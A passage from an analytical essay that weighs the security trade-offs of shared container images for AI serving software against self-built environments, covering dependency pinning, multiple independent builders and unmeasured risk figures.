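Whether diversity is worth its cost depends on the circumstances. *Correlated failures, diversification and information security risk* (2011) mathematically models the downtime that attacks cause, with spending on prevention, diversity and repair as the choices. It gives conditions under which diversity is worthwhile, which is more useful than a general rule, but applying them requires values for the model's inputs.

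### The case for one expert publisher

Schneier's remaining objection is also the best argument for shared images. He wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. In the worked example, this corresponds to a risk of 0.5% for the publisher and 2% for everyone else.

There is little evidence that shared images reduce risk. Kapelinski and colleagues found that 113 repositories account for 60.6% of Docker Hub's downloads, but among the images they scanned, the more popular ones didn't have fewer known flaws. A count of known flaws doesn't measure how often images are compromised, and the study didn't cover self-built images.

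There is better evidence that careful choices made centrally can reduce risks that individual users can't. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated how malicious updates spread through npm. Pinning direct dependencies didn't make a project safer from these updates, and it left projects with 498 or more dependencies more exposed. A developer can pin the packages a project requests by name, but the maintainers of those packages decide whether to pin their own dependencies.

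He and colleagues attribute the added exposure to the way npm chooses versions, so Python projects may not have the same problem. The result also doesn't apply to an image digest, which fixes every file at once. Coordinated pinning helped in the simulation. When 100 important packages pinned their dependencies, the average spread of a malicious update fell by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass a complete pinned list on to their users, the reduction could reach 75%.

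A shared image gives every user the same complete set of packages, with each version fixed by the publisher. This is one of the strongest arguments for images, but it holds only if the publisher chose a clean set, and the publisher's own build tools and accounts remain exposed to attack.

### Several builders instead of one

A middle option between one publisher and 1,000 self-builders is for a few competent groups to each build the software. This option has two versions with very different effects.

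In the first version, the groups publish separate images and split the users between them. Suppose five publishers each serve 200 of the 1,000 companies, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of a poisoned image. The expected number of victims is still 5, but the standard deviation falls from 70.5 to about 31.5. A single incident hits 200 companies instead of 1,000, but incidents occur in about one year in 40 instead of one in 200. Splitting the users helps if large failures are disproportionately harmful, and it doesn't raise the expected number of victims unless the smaller publishers are less careful. If each had a 1% risk, the expected number would double.

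Users of vLLM can already choose between images from the vLLM project, Red Hat, Intel and others. These images share much of their source code, so a malicious change to vLLM itself could reach all of them. A company that runs images from two publishers side by side raises its own risk to about 1%, because an attacker who poisons either image gets in. As Schneier points out, a diverse network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

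In the second version, several groups build the same image from the same source, and users accept it only if the digests match. An attacker then has to poison more than one build. If two builders each have an independent 0.5% risk of being compromised, the chance that an attacker compromises both is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

If two builders must agree and one is offline or compromised, nobody gets an update, not even an urgent security fix. With three builders, of whom only two must agree, one can fail without blocking updates, and the risk is still only about one in 13,000.

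Independent builders can't remove the risk that they share. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the 0.5% risk come from malicious source code or packages, and 0.3 from the build system and the publishing accounts. A second builder reduces the 0.3 to almost nothing, but the 0.2 remains because both builders include the same malware. Adding more builders doesn't lower it.

Images, especially GPU images, rarely rebuild to the same digest, so for now builders would have to compare layers and have people review the ones that differ.

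Users would also need a tool that requires several approvals. LiteLLM's example Kubernetes policy needs only one match, so adding a second builder without changing the rule to require both would weaken the check. An attacker could then use whichever builder was easier to compromise.

### What nobody has measured

The worked example needs five numbers. For most of them, the closest published measurement answers a different question.

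| Number in the example | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly risk for a self-builder | none seems to exist | how many companies that build their own AI servers suffer a compromise each year |
| 0.5% yearly risk for a shared image | three trusted publishers' images known to be poisoned in 2026 | how many comparable publishers there are, and how many cases nobody has found |
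| Half of self-builders hit by one package | 88% of 2,337 packages allowed a bad LiteLLM release | the share of companies, as opposed to packages, that installed it |
| Every image user hit | download totals for some malicious releases | how many separate companies downloaded them, and how many others had pinned a digest |
| The same harm to every victim | lists of the files and keys that the malware looked for | which credentials it obtained and what thieves did with them |

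The first two rows matter most because their ratio determines whether sharing lowers the expected number of victims. Estimating the second row also requires defining a comparable publisher. Most of Docker Hub's 12.7 million repositories have almost no users and aren't worth attacking, so dividing three incidents by all of them would understate the risk. Counting only the few hundred most popular publishers could give a figure near or above the example's 0.5%.

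Registry operators could fill in much of the fourth row, because they can see which accounts and addresses downloaded a malicious image and whether requests named a tag or a digest. Companies that investigate break-ins could help with the first row by recording whether each victim ran a self-built environment or someone else's image. They would also have to find out how common each arrangement is among companies that weren't attacked, because many victims may have used shared images only because most companies do.
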